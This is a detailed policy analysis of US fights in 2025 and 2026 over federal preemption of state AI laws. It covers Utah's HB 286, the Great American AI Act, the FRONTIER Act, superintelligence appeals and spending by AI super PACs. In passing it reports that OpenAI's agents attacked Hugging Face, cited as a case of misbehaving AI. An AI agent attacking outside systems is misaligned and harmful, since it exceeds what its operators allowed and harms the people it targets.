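Colorado's law on algorithmic discrimination is the only state law that Trump's order names. Trump argued that the law might force AI models to give false results to avoid treating protected groups differently. Suppose hiring software gives women lower scores because a company promoted few of them in the past. By Trump's argument, a developer who raises their scores makes the software less truthful. A fairness advocate would reply that the original scores were only guesses based on biased records, not facts about the applicants.

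Trump didn't mention laws on frontier models, but they were at risk too. The commerce secretary's list had to include laws that might unconstitutionally compel developers to disclose information, and both California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act depend on disclosure. A national disclosure standard could have displaced both.

Child-safety laws fared better. Trump told Sacks and the White House science adviser to draft a federal law overriding state AI laws, but forbade them to propose overriding state protections for children. He also exempted rules on data centres and on state governments' own use of AI, but not discrimination laws or frontier laws. Cruz had offered Blackburn much the same terms in June. Trump's child-safety exemption applied only to the proposed federal law, though the White House also said it wouldn't target state laws that prevent fraud or protect consumers and children,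 according to the Los Angeles Times' *Trump tried to block states from regulating AI* (2026).

On March 20, 2026, the White House published its framework for the federal law. It urged Congress to override state laws that conflicted with the administration's policy, and to protect children, intellectual property and free speech. Those three protections correspond almost exactly to the "kids, creators, and conservatives" Blackburn had said she was defending when she abandoned Cruz's compromise. A senator with her priorities could now get much of what she wanted from a law that did nothing about catastrophic risk.

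### Which state laws conservatives defended

The coalition stayed together after the order. Some of Trump's Republican supporters opposed it, as did the Democrats, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). The Los Angeles Times reports that state legislators, including Republicans, introduced more AI bills in 2026 than in 2025. But some Republican state leaders cited the order as a reason to block bills.

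Conservatives who resisted preemption mostly talked about states' powers and children. Steinhauser, the Republican who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, praised states' work on child safety and consumer protection and wanted them to "continue to lead on AI protections", according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator in Utah, wanted states to keep control over children's online safety, deepfakes and fraud. Neither man listed discrimination. The Washington Examiner also reports that Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project, which campaigns against the power of large technology companies, did include civil rights laws among those she feared losing.

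Conservatives who believe that states should make their own rules protect state discrimination laws from Congress, even laws they dislike. That helps fairness-and-bias advocates, but it doesn't stop a state from replacing its own law, as Colorado did in May. The Los Angeles Times reported in June that the White House had given no sign of suing any state over an AI law, but Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports that the Justice Department had gone to court over Colorado's law before the state replaced it. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) complained that the replacement removed "many important safety and testing requirements". Even after the replacement, the FTC's commissioners voted 2 to 0 on July 1 to seek comments on a policy statement proposing that a law like Colorado's would give way wherever it conflicted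 with federal regulation. EPIC answered that the FTC had no such authority.

Democrats as well as conservatives helped undo Colorado's law. The Democratic governor had doubted it from the start, and a legislature with a Democratic majority rewrote it. Legislators in other states also retreated from broad rules holding developers responsible for bias, after governors vetoed or derailed several such bills. They turned to narrower bills about chatbots and the software that employers use, some of which still address bias. The evidence doesn't show that an alliance with conservatives made fairness laws harder to pass. But fairness advocates could expect little help from those conservatives when the dispute was about discrimination itself rather than who should regulate it.

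### Utah's HB 286

Fiefia's own bill tested conservative allies more directly. Fiefia was a Republican, his party controlled the Utah legislature, and a Republican president objected to the bill. Fiefia had worked in technology sales at Google and the software company Workday before entering the legislature in January 2025. In his first year he wrote a law requiring social media companies to let users take their data to rival services.

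Fiefia's House Bill 286 was a frontier safety bill much like SB 53. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that it covered developers that train models with more than 10^26 operations, and placed the heaviest duties on those earning at least $500 million a year. Those companies would have had to publish a safety plan and report safety incidents to a state office within 15 days. Employees who exposed wrongdoing would have gained a right to sue. The bill would also have required a child-protection plan for any chatbot with a million monthly users that minors could foreseeably reach, which gave conservatives who cared mainly about children a reason to vote for rules on catastrophic risk.

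A House committee approved the bill without dissent. Then, on February 12, 2026, the White House Office of Intergovernmental Affairs wrote to Kirk Cullimore Jr., the Republican leader of the state Senate, that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill and considered it "unfixable". The White House had promised to leave child-safety laws alone, but it still opposed this bill, which combined a child-protection plan with other provisions. Broadband Breakfast reports that the bill died in the Senate, while Keith (2026), in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, writes that Fiefia withdrew it. Both may be right, since sponsors often withdraw bills they can't pass.

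The LessWrong reader who feared betrayal had predicted that many conservative allies would "evaporate" if Trump turned against them. The bill's fate fits that prediction better than anything in the moratorium fight, because Trump had never publicly endorsed the moratorium, whereas his staff objected to this bill in writing. The size of the effect is unknown, because the bill might have struggled in the Senate anyway, and without a final vote there, nobody can count the senators who changed their minds.

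Fiefia ran for the state Senate, and in the Republican primary on June 23 he beat a sitting senator, Dan McCay, by 69.5 percent to 30.5. A week before the primary, he joined 202 other state lawmakers in opposing a new proposal in Congress to limit state AI laws. He plans to reintroduce his bill in the coming session.

The primary result should reassure Republicans who fear that a safety bill will end their careers. It is much weaker evidence that voters wanted the bill, because voters in a single district were choosing between two politicians with records on many subjects. The White House could stop the bill even though it could not punish its author. So safety advocates in a Republican legislature should distinguish sponsors who have their own reasons for supporting a bill from colleagues who go along because nobody has objected yet. Such colleagues may account for most of a unanimous committee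 vote.

### The Great American AI Act

By spring 2026, some administration officials had begun to take catastrophic risk more seriously. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, traces this to Anthropic's April announcement of Mythos, a model with unprecedented skill at cyberattacks. In early June, Trump ordered federal agencies to set up voluntary reviews of new frontier models. Days later, on June 4, Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a 269-page draft of the Great American AI Act.

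Obernolte had supported the moratorium even though he had once said that Congress couldn't "preempt something with nothing". He now had a replacement to offer. He had spent months looking for a Democratic partner, and Trahan wrote that she joined him because of Mythos.

The draft would have applied to frontier developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. They would have had to publish plans for managing catastrophic risk, defined as a foreseeable risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or doing over $1 billion of damage. They would also have had to report serious incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives were in immediate danger. A licensed outside auditor would have checked their work every six months. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) gives the maximum penalty as $1 million a day.

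In exchange, states would have lost, for three years, the power to enforce laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models. They could still have regulated how people use AI. Unless Congress renewed them, the limit on state laws and the federal duties on transparency and audits would have expired together, so AI companies couldn't have kept preemption while the safety rules lapsed.

Federal rules could do more than state ones, according to Bullock, a researcher at the Institute for Law & AI. A company can satisfy California's SB 53 with a vague safety framework. Musk's xAI did so with a short, general document, and California had no realistic way to demand better. Under the draft, the Commerce Department could have set a minimum standard. Illinois legislators had just passed a bill requiring outside audits, but companies would pay their own auditors, and the state would have little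 power to discipline lenient ones. The Commerce Department could have licensed auditors and written rules against conflicts of interest. All this depended on the department, whose secretary, Lutnick, had shown little interest in AI safety.

Bullock also found gaps in the draft. It would have protected employees only if they reported a violation of federal law, though a company might do something dangerous without breaking any law. A developer that hired an auditor and gave it the right records might have been free to ignore its findings. He still called the draft the best federal framework for frontier AI anybody had proposed, but he thought passing it would do more harm than good because it overrode too many state laws.

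### Safety rules paid for with other people's laws

Trahan and Obernolte presented the limit on state laws as narrow. Trahan's office named two California laws that would lose at least part of their force: AB 2013, on disclosing training data, and a law on watermarking AI-generated content. Her office added that frontier safety laws in California, New York and Illinois would be "federalized".

Bullock thinks courts would have gone further. The words "specifically regulating" had never appeared in a federal law on preemption, but judges usually look at what a state law does rather than what the state calls it. In *National Meat Association v. Harris*, the Supreme Court considered a California ban on selling meat from mistreated pigs. Federal law forbade states to regulate slaughterhouses, and the court decided that the sales ban did so in effect. Suppose a state forbids companies to offer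 children a chatbot that flirts with them. The law appears to regulate use, but if a company can obey it only by retraining the model, a judge might apply the same reasoning and decide that it regulates development.

Bullock therefore expected courts to strike down much of Texas's AI law, which forbids developing systems to make child sexual abuse material, and Colorado's replacement for its discrimination law. He thought California's privacy rules on automated decisions would be struck down too. It was uncertain whether chatbot laws such as Idaho's would survive. He worried even more about losing the laws that states would otherwise have passed between 2027 and 2029, as AI became more dangerous and voters demanded more regulation.

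If he is right, child-safety groups and fairness advocates would have lost much of what was traded away for rules that safety advocates wanted. A year earlier, Blackburn had accepted protection for her own causes and left those of safety advocates exposed, and now safety advocates could do the same to her side of the coalition.

The most prominent safety groups refused. Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman who leads Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), called preemption a "generational mistake" that would turn a minimum standard for AI rules into a maximum. Steinhauser welcomed the draft's attention to catastrophic risk and loss of control, but said this didn't justify stopping states from writing their own safeguards.

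Many others also opposed the draft. Liz Shuler, president of the AFL-CIO, the largest American union federation, rejected any attempt to limit what states can do (MeriTalk, *House Lawmakers Unveil AI Draft That Would Preempt Some State Laws*). The leaders of the House Democrats' commission on AI said the draft "cannot serve as the basis for productive dialogue" (Hendrix, 2026, *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*). On June 16, Fiefia and the other state lawmakers, from 42 states, warned that the technology industry would "almost certainly weaponize" the provision in court. The draft's supporters included two technology trade groups.

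This was some evidence that safety groups would stay loyal to their partners, but it was only a moderate test because many safety advocates had their own reasons to dislike the deal. Bullock, whose article is almost entirely about catastrophic risk, opposed the draft partly because states had passed frontier AI laws much more easily than Congress had. He feared that Congress would lock in the rules of 2026 just as advances in the models made them outdated.

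### Can a coalition built to block make a deal?

ARI criticised the draft and, in the week of its release, began advertising in Massachusetts to urge Trahan to oppose a ban on state AI laws. Leicht writes in *The Flood* that the advertisements did not mention the bill's safety rules and emphasised preemption, which they linked to civil rights violations, murders and school shootings. One ended with images of a candlelight vigil for dead children.

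Leicht thinks the safety groups had made two bets. The first was that the terms on offer would improve as more voters paid attention to AI, so they wanted to defeat early deals. The second was on the broad alliance against the moratorium, which was good at blocking proposals but whose members agreed on little else. Leicht thinks the alliance couldn't trade preemption for rules on catastrophic risk alone, because most of its members, including child-safety groups, unions and populists, would never accept that deal.

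He admits that he liked the draft and that it would probably have failed whatever the safety groups did. He worries more about what other politicians learned from its reception. A representative who cares about catastrophic risk but disagrees with the coalition about copyright or privacy has now seen a safety group run advertisements against a colleague who proposed the most ambitious federal safety rules so far. That representative might reasonably choose to work on another subject.

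The advertisements support Leicht's charge better than the refusal does. Bullock's objections show that someone who cared only about catastrophic risk could reject the draft on its merits. But ARI started its campaign days before the draft came out, and the advertisements, as Leicht describes them, seem designed to hold a coalition together rather than to get a better safety bill. They also relied on the causes of ARI's partners, including civil rights. Fairness advocates may have welcomed that, since a safety group was at last spending money on one of their arguments.

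Bullock proposed what he calls one-to-one preemption, in which Congress would override state rules on audits, disclosure and incident reports only if it replaced them with strong federal rules on the same subjects. He predicted that most safety advocates, and others such as child-safety groups, would support such a bill or at least stop opposing it. Trahan and Obernolte tested that prediction seven weeks after the draft appeared.

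### The FRONTIER Act

On July 23, they introduced the safety part of the draft as a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026) explains that the bill would stop states from placing new duties on developers in only three areas: disclosure about catastrophic risk, outside audits and incident reports. States could still protect minors, apply their general laws, and regulate the companies and people who use AI. The summary doesn't mention the three-year limit, which matters because a narrow but permanent override could hurt safety advocates more than a broad one that expires.

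The bill also had stronger safety rules. The largest developers, with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in spending on AI development, would need continuing assessments by a licensed outside body. That body would judge whether a developer had reduced a model's dangers enough for its benefits to outweigh them. Advocates of a halt are unlikely to accept that standard. If the body found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to refer the matter to the secretary of commerce within 72 hours. The secretary could then suspend the model's development or use, first for up to 45 days and then for up to 90 days at a time. Companies that disobeyed could owe $10 million a day. These provisions partly met Bullock's complaint that auditors' findings had no clear consequences.

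The bill got a much warmer reception. *What They're Saying*, from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, quotes Bullock calling it "by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced, in any jurisdiction". Nathan Calvin, who had lobbied for SB 1047 and now worked for Encode, found it meaningfully better than the draft, and Leicht thought it was worth trying to pass. The socially conservative Alliance for a Better Future praised it as a targeted approach.

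Encode had helped lead the fight against the moratorium, so its response shows that at least one important member of the blocking coalition could negotiate. The Alliance for a Better Future's praise also suggests that some social conservatives will accept a federal law on catastrophic risk if states can still protect children, so Leicht may be wrong about them. But Trahan's office chose which nine organisations to quote, and they didn't include ARI or any union or civil rights group. Their absence doesn't prove opposition, but Shuler had rejected any preemption of the states' power to regulate how companies develop and use AI, so Leicht may be right about the unions.

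The change in which state laws would be preempted probably explains much of the difference. Under the June draft, safety advocates would have gotten federal rules partly in exchange for laws on children, training data and automated decisions. Under the July bill, they would mainly give up SB 53, the RAISE Act and the Illinois law, which they had won themselves, so they could accept the trade without betraying anyone. The bill could still leave companies under neither state nor federal rules for months or years, so the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, which works on independent audits of AI, wanted state laws to stay in force until the federal rules replacing them were ready.

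### What waiting won

Trahan moved further after the November elections gave her party both chambers. On November 19, she released an outline that replaced the bill's limit on state laws with floor preemption, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Public Citizen had asked for a federal floor on November 18, 2025. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), citing Politico, reports that she also wants wider incident reporting, along with disclosure and audits for AI systems that help build new ones.

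| Proposal | Federal safety duties | State laws overridden |
|---|---|---|
| Moratorium, May 2025 | Essentially none | Almost all laws aimed specifically at AI, for ten years |
| Great American AI Act draft, June 2026 | Safety plans, incident reports and audits | Laws on developing AI models, for three years |
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | Similar duties, with emergency orders against dangerous models | New duties on catastrophic-risk disclosure, audits and incident reports |
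| Trahan's outline, November 2026 | Wider reporting, with audits of AI that builds AI | Only laws less protective than the federal one |

Safety advocates have a good answer to Leicht, because each proposal was better for them than the one before. If they had supported the June draft out of fear that nothing better would come, they might have lost the chance of the July bill. Even people who want preemption agree that delay has helped its opponents. Andy Jung of TechFreedom, a technology policy group, warned in May that "the longer you wait, the harder it gets to do preemption", as Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Debate In Congress's Hands* (2026) reports. States kept passing laws, and with each one more people stood to lose something if Congress preempted them.

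But it is hard to tell how much the refusal itself achieved. Trahan's office said seven weeks of feedback had narrowed the preemption, and much of that feedback may have come from people like Bullock, who said publicly what they would accept, rather than from advertisements. The news also changed, and Caleb Knapp of Secure AI Now, one of the groups that praised the July bill, pointed to recent cases of misbehaving AI, including the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents that month. Trahan also released her November outline after an election that safety groups couldn't have counted on in June.

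Waiting was also risky. On June 12, the administration used its export-control powers to forbid Anthropic to give foreigners access to Fable 5, a model of the same class as Mythos, which in practice forced Anthropic to withdraw the model from the public. Bullock thinks officials will keep improvising until Congress gives them a proper procedure. The FRONTIER Act would have let the federal government restrict a model on grounds of imminent catastrophe only through the act's emergency orders, with hearings and court review. Fiefia later complained that "Three years is a lifetime in AI". He meant that states shouldn't have to wait that long to act, but the remark also applies to safety advocates who keep waiting for a better federal bill.

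None of the improved versions has become law. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reports that in September Obernolte hoped for a November hearing and a December House vote. By mid-November the bill had 11 co-sponsors from both parties, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). Unfinished bills expire when the new Congress begins in January, so someone will have to reintroduce it.

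The November version may also be the hardest to pass. Obernolte hasn't agreed to the changes, and Trahan may go ahead without him. Technology companies want one set of rules, but a floor would let each state add stricter ones. Matt Schruers, who leads the Computer and Communications Industry Association, a trade group, told a panel in Washington on December 1 that he cared less about preemption than about a consistent national approach. A floor wouldn't give him one, so his members have little reason to ask Republicans to vote for it. The bill would need some Republican votes in the Senate and Trump's signature.

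The industry could instead support a bill proposed by Anthropic. In November, Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) reported that the company had sent members of Congress a draft that would also require safety plans, incident reports and outside reviews. The draft would override some state laws on those subjects, and the government would have to ask a federal judge before halting a model. Safety advocates who insist on a federal floor that states can exceed will therefore have to argue against a company that has often been on their side.

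Fiefia, who was on the December panel with Schruers, would let the federal government handle catastrophic risks that cross state lines and leave other matters to the states. His position is closer to the July bill than to the November outline, and it suggests that some Republicans might accept a narrow exchange. Alan Butler of EPIC, the third panellist, wanted Congress to match the strongest state protections. None of the three expected a comprehensive AI law within a year, though Schruers expected some movement.

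## October 2025 to December 2026: joint declarations, election money and the new Congress

While Congress argued over preemption, prominent populists signed three public appeals with safety advocates between October 2025 and May 2026. Some asked for a ban on superintelligence, which Hawley had not done at NatCon. Signing an appeal is much easier than voting for a bill, so what the signatories did when Trump disagreed with them matters more.

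### Three appeals and who signed them

The Future of Life Institute released its Statement on Superintelligence on October 22, 2025. Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope’s AI advisor call for superintelligence ban* reports that the signatories wanted to prohibit the development of superintelligence until there was "broad scientific consensus" that it would be safe and controllable, and "strong public buy-in". Bannon and the conservative radio host Glenn Beck signed, as did Susan Rice, Barack Obama's former national security adviser. Other signatories included Hinton, Bengio, Prince Harry and the Pope's adviser on AI. The Future of Life Institute's *Over 65,000 Sign to Ban the Development of Superintelligence* also mentions seven former members of Congress from both parties.

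Bannon had closed NatCon seven weeks earlier with a warning about AI's unknown dangers, and he was now calling for a ban on superintelligent AI. The Star's *US right-wing media figures, tech pioneers call for superintelligent AI ban* (2025) described his support as a sign of possible unease among populists, while people with Silicon Valley ties held influential posts under Trump. But the statement wasn't tied to a bill, so he risked little by signing it.

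Fairness-and-bias advocates had no visible part in this appeal. Gizmodo's *Prince Harry and Steve Bannon join forces against superintelligence development* quotes the signatories' list of dangers, which includes extinction, economic obsolescence and the loss of civil liberties but not discrimination. The institute named scientists, executives, artists and politicians among its prominent supporters, but nobody known mainly for work on biased software.

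The institute then sought a broader agreement. In January 2026, religious groups, unions, conservative broadcasters and progressive organisations met in New Orleans to ratify 33 principles, which the institute published on March 4 as the Pro-Human AI Declaration. *This is What it Means to be Pro-Human* (Hardin, 2026) describes several workshops where participants had drafted the text. They kept the conditional ban on superintelligence and also wanted off-switches for powerful systems, independent review of highly autonomous ones before development, and criminal penalties for executives whose systems cause catastrophic harm. Other principles cover children's attachment to chatbots, protecting families and faith communities, and sharing AI's economic benefits.

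The organisations that signed *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) include the Institute for Family Studies and the Congress of Christian Leaders on the right, and the American Federation of Teachers and Progressive Democrats of America on the left. The AFL-CIO's technology institute and the actors' union SAG-AFTRA also signed. Bannon, Beck and Rice signed again.

Some of this agreement is vague. In the version of the Future of Life Institute's *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) dated to the New Orleans meeting, signatories only "agree with the spirit" of the principles. One principle is that people should share AI's prosperity "broadly". Union leaders and Geoffrey Miller, who had denounced universal basic income at NatCon, all signed, but they would probably disagree about any law that carried this principle out. The principles on off-switches and superintelligence are more definite,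 and a legislator could turn them into a bill without first working out what the signatories meant.

None of the 33 principles mentions discrimination or bias. Some groups and people who work on present harms signed anyway, including TechEquity, the Center for AI and Digital Policy, and Meredith Whittaker, who co-founded the AI Now Institute to study the social effects of AI. But the list of organisations doesn't include the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights, the Electronic Privacy Information Center or Gebru's institute, all of which had signed the Demand Progress letter against the moratorium. It isn't clear why the drafters left discrimination out. They may have worried about losing conservatives, since Trump had attacked "DEI ideology" in AI two months before the New Orleans meeting.

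The third appeal came from the right alone. In May 2026, Humans First organised a letter in which more than 60 of Trump's allies asked him to require testing and government approval of potentially dangerous frontier models before companies deploy them. Axios' *60+ MAGA allies tell Trump to vet AI before release* (2026) reports that they compared such models to nuclear systems and aircraft, and mentioned models that could help design biological weapons or break into critical infrastructure. The demand was stricter than anything in SB 53 or the final RAISE Act, neither of which requires a company to get permission before releasing a model.

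About three dozen church leaders signed, according to WCBM's *Trump allies push for government testing, approval of ‘potentially dangerous’ AI systems*. So did Bannon, Toscano and Amy Kremer, who chairs Humans First. The signatories appealed to "America First" and praised Trump's leadership, so they were clearly not seeking support from the left or from fairness-and-bias advocates. The Decoder's *MAGA-aligned groups want government oversight of frontier AI models* also lists Miller, Steinhauser and Van Beek, who already belonged to the safety movement or worked for its organisations. All three are real conservatives, as AE Studio had recommended, but their signatures aren't evidence that the movement had persuaded anyone new. The church leaders' signatures are better evidence of that.

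Trump did not do what they asked. On May 21, less than a week after receiving the letter, he called off the signing of an order that only set out voluntary controls, The Standard's *As Trump cheerleads for AI some in MAGA world fret* reports. Fortune's *Tech billionaires convince Trump to back off AI executive order* (2026) attributed the cancellation to the industry's influence. Trump signed the order on June 2 with one change. In *Trump Signs Executive Order For AI Testing Prior To Frontier Model Releases*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) thought doing nothing was no longer a realistic option. If so, the letter may have helped a little, along with the alarm over Mythos. But testing remained voluntary, and nobody needed the government's approval. At the end of July, ARI's *AI Leaders Letter on OpenAI Hugging Face Incident* (2026) was still asking the administration for a clear, rules-based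 process for assessing advanced AI.

### The Pro-Human Assembly

On September 15, 2026, the Future of Life Institute held a Pro-Human Assembly in Washington, based on the Declaration. Bernie Sanders, the socialist senator from Vermont, spoke first, and Bannon followed him. Other speakers included Blackburn, the Democratic senator Richard Blumenthal, the Republican representative Chip Roy, the president of the American Federation of Teachers, and the Catholic archbishop of San Francisco.

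Sanders and Greg Casar, who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, announced a bill to ban superintelligence permanently. According to Scripps News, Sanders said it would also immediately pause advanced AI development until there were clear safety rules. He also wanted binding international rules. The bill goes further than the Declaration, whose signatories would lift the ban once scientists and the public were satisfied.

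Bannon hoped to pressure Trump into acting without Congress. "This is not legislation; this has to be executive action," he said. He accused AI companies of covering up the danger of their products while using the public's alarm to build "a moat, a cartel". In his view, companies that ask for safety rules want the public to bear the risks while they keep the profits.

They also disagreed about China. Curi's *AI alarm brings Bernie, Bannon together at D.C. summit* (2026) reports that Sanders wanted Trump to negotiate a pause with Xi Jinping, while Bannon wanted to cut China off from American chips and technology before turning to rules at home. These plans could conflict, since Xi might be less willing to sign a treaty with a government trying to shut China out of AI. Sanders's spokesperson told reporters that the two men were not coordinating and did not wish to appear together, according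 to Il Foglio's *Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon join forces against the “tech oligarchs”* (2026).

So the institute had an alliance of sorts with Sanders and another with Bannon. The two men weren't allied with each other, and this was hardly even a single-issue campaign, because they didn't want the same decision from the same institution. Separate alliances can still be useful, since a Republican who distrusts Sanders can listen to Bannon. But the institute still had to find a proposal that both would accept, and it hadn't found one by September.

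Bannon's charge about a cartel is awkward for safety advocates because Anthropic, one of the companies asking for safety rules, had supported SB 53, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, was helping to pay for the movement's election campaigns. Some fairness-and-bias advocates had long had similar suspicions. Safety advocates who want to ally with either group would therefore benefit from staying visibly independent of the AI companies, even friendly ones.

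A day after the assembly, safety groups and several of the Declaration's signatories made more precise requests in a letter to the Senate published by ARI (2026). They asked for mandatory safety standards set by the government, compulsory independent audits, and a federal floor that states could exceed. They wrote that the most advanced systems present "substantial catastrophic and plausibly existential risks to humanity". Consumer Reports, Public Citizen, Common Cause and Demand Progress Action signed the letter alongside the Center for AI Safety Action Fund and the Institute for Family Studies. Consumer and democracy groups had rarely endorsed such a blunt statement about extinction. But the signatories asked for nothing on discrimination, and no large civil rights organisation signed.

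### Which conservatives held their position

Il Foglio reports that Trump telephoned the head of the chip maker Nvidia on stage in Los Angeles that month and said that AI would not destroy the world. He called the fear a hoax spread by his political opponents or perhaps by China. It also reports that Sacks was urging Trump not to give in to apocalyptic warnings, and that Trump's chief of staff, Susie Wiles, was trying and failing to counter Sacks. The newspaper presents this as common knowledge in Washington and names no source, so the details may be wrong.

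The best-known conservative allies stayed, although the LessWrong reader who feared betrayal had predicted that such allies would disappear in just this situation. Bannon spoke at the assembly, as did Blackburn and Roy, both serving Republicans. The Institute for Family Studies signed the letter to the Senate the next day. In October, Humans First published an "America First AI Policy" platform. *Conservative AI safety group proposes export controls, visa restrictions* (Gold, 2026) describes the platform as part of the group's push for stronger guardrails. Even Byron Donalds, the Republican elected governor of Florida in November, endorsed state AI rules after a super PAC opposed to such rules had spent over $2 million on advertisements supporting him.

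This is better evidence of loyalty than the moratorium fight, because Trump's view was now public, but it is still only moderate. Trump had mocked the fear of AI, but he hadn't ordered anyone to stop expressing it, and none of these people had to vote against him. Bannon had also chosen a plan that depends on changing Trump's mind, so he could criticise the companies without opposing the president. Utah's senators had faced a harder test that February, when the White House objected to Fiefia's bill.

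Allies with their own audiences or organisations seem to have been steadier than legislators who answer to party leaders. Bannon's listeners and the Institute for Family Studies' donors can reward consistency. A state senator whose leader has just received a letter from the White House has fewer reasons to hold out.

A standing alliance with nationalists could also commit safety groups to policies that hinder their work. A group that had promised to support the whole Humans First platform would have to defend its visa restrictions as well as its export controls on chips. Many safety advocates favour the export controls, but the visa restrictions could keep out foreign researchers, some of whom work on AI safety.

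### Two networks of election money

Safety advocates had also begun to spend heavily on elections through super PACs, which may spend unlimited sums if they don't coordinate with candidates. Public First launched to oppose Leading the Future, a super PAC started a few months earlier, in August 2025, with the support of Andreessen's investment firm and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Leading the Future wants light regulation and one set of national rules that overrides state laws. Brad Carson, who also leads ARI, runs Public First with Chris Stewart, a Republican former congressman from Utah.

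Both networks have one arm for Democrats and another for Republicans. In July 2026, a nonprofit linked to Public First announced a $15 million project to win conservative support for AI safeguards (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *AI watchdog Public First Action launches $15 million conservative AI project*). Anthropic has given millions to this nonprofit, on the condition that none of the money goes to elections. Amodei gave $1 million of his own money to the super PACs (Sledge, 2026, *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*).

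Most of the table comes from a Bloomberg tally republished by NDTV Profit. The donors' sums come from Sledge and from Stan (2026), *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*.

| | Public First | Leading the Future |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | Stronger AI safeguards | Light federal rules that override state laws |
| Known donors | Amodei ($1 million) and other safety advocates | Andreessen and his partner Ben Horowitz ($25 million each), Brockman ($25 million) |
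| Spending | Over $63 million, by its own count | At least $54 million |
| Candidates elected to Congress | 10 of 17 (59 percent) | 41 of 48 (85 percent), with two races still uncalled |
| New York's 12th District | About $15 million for Alex Bores | About $8 million against him |

The biggest fight between Public First and Leading the Future was over Alex Bores, the New York assemblymember who had sponsored the RAISE Act. He ran in the June Democratic primary for a congressional seat in Manhattan. Public First spent nearly twice as much supporting him as Leading the Future spent opposing him, but he lost.

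Leading the Future could claim to have shown other legislators what happens to sponsors of AI laws. But Stan reports that the winner, Micah Lasher, also campaigned on AI safety, so the network may have spent $8 million to replace one supporter of AI rules with another. The race also damaged the network. Employees of OpenAI protested, and Brockman withdrew a planned second gift of $25 million. Ron Conway, its only named Democratic donor, said in October that he would not give again. Guardrails Alliance, a super PAC with a background among workers and activists, had launched in June to fight industry groups.

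After that, both networks mostly stayed out of close races. Sledge calculated in late October that 5 percent of their direct spending had gone to contested general elections. The main exception was South Carolina's Senate race, where groups linked to Leading the Future supported the Republican Darline Graham in the final weeks. The Democrat Annie Andrews, who had called her "Data Center Darline", defeated her.

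### Why the totals differ

Published figures for this spending range from $79 million to $250 million. The largest, from *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026), covers the cryptocurrency industry as well as AI. The smallest, which Stan cites from White's tracker of election money, covers only AI super PACs in 68 House and Senate races.

Bloomberg's figures for the two networks add up to $117 million and probably include money that the tracker leaves out. Leading the Future spent its $2 million on Donalds in a race for governor, and Public First gave $3 million to a separate committee supporting Scott Wiener's campaign for Congress, according to UA.News' *AI-linked committees spent $4.8m backing losing Graham*. These two items account for only $5 million of the $38 million gap. The rest may come from nonprofit advertising, running costs or Public First counting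 its own spending generously.

The same problem affects individual races. Depending on the report, the money behind Graham was about $2 million, $4.1 million or $4.8 million. The lowest figure covers only Leading the Future's Republican arm, and the highest adds a second super PAC linked to the network. For the Bores primary, Sledge found $21.3 million in federal records, while Stan's figures add up to about $23 million. None of these differences changes the main comparison, which is that the two networks spent roughly similar sums, with Public First spending somewhat more.

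Combining AI money with cryptocurrency money causes a larger misunderstanding. White reports that the two industries put nearly three-quarters of their money into competitive races and that their side lost nine of the first twelve called. They spent $74.7 million on the losing side, but more than $64 million of that was cryptocurrency money in a single race, the Ohio Senate election that Sherrod Brown won. White's finding is therefore mostly about cryptocurrency and doesn't contradict Sledge's finding that the AI networks avoided close general elections.

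### What the money achieved

Win rates are a poor measure of influence, so Leading the Future's 85 percent against Public First's 59 percent is weak evidence that it had more effect. White describes a strategy of giving fairly small sums to candidates who are almost certain to win, which earns their goodwill and improves the donor's record. If a super PAC supported 40 candidates who each had a 95 percent chance of winning without its help and 8 who each had an even chance, it should expect 42 winners even if its money changed nothing, compared with Leading the Future's 41 out of 48.

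The Democratic wave makes the results even harder to interpret. Democrats won Senate seats in Texas, Iowa, Kansas and South Carolina, which Trump had carried by 18 points two years earlier. Any group that supported Republicans in close races was likely to see many of them lose. Stan, citing a tally by Fortune, reports that in the closest races, most Republicans supported by either AI network lost. Public First's Republicans did worse than its Democrats, even though it had the more popular position on AI. So Graham's defeat doesn't prove that voters punished her for the industry's money, though Carson took it as proof that being "pro-data center can't help you".

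The more useful result for safety advocates is that two sponsors of state AI bills won House seats. Wiener wrote SB 1047 and SB 53, and Manny Rutinel was one of the three main sponsors of Colorado's law on algorithmic discrimination. Safety groups had played no visible part in passing the Colorado law, but Public First, a network funded by safety advocates, spent $600,000 against Rutinel's Republican opponent, by White's count. Rutinel might have won without this help, since another group spent more to support him in the primary and the wave helped him too. But safety advocates can now point to at least one example of something they have done for fairness-and-bias advocates.

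Public First, which supported candidates from both parties, also spent $960,000 to help Rhett Marques win the Republican primary in Alabama's 2nd District. A federal court had drawn that district in 2023 so that Black voters could elect a candidate of their choice, and White notes that it had since been redrawn to favour Republicans. The Democratic incumbent, Shomari Figures, beat Marques anyway. Public First was choosing between Republicans and did not attack Figures, but a civil rights group might not consider that distinction important.

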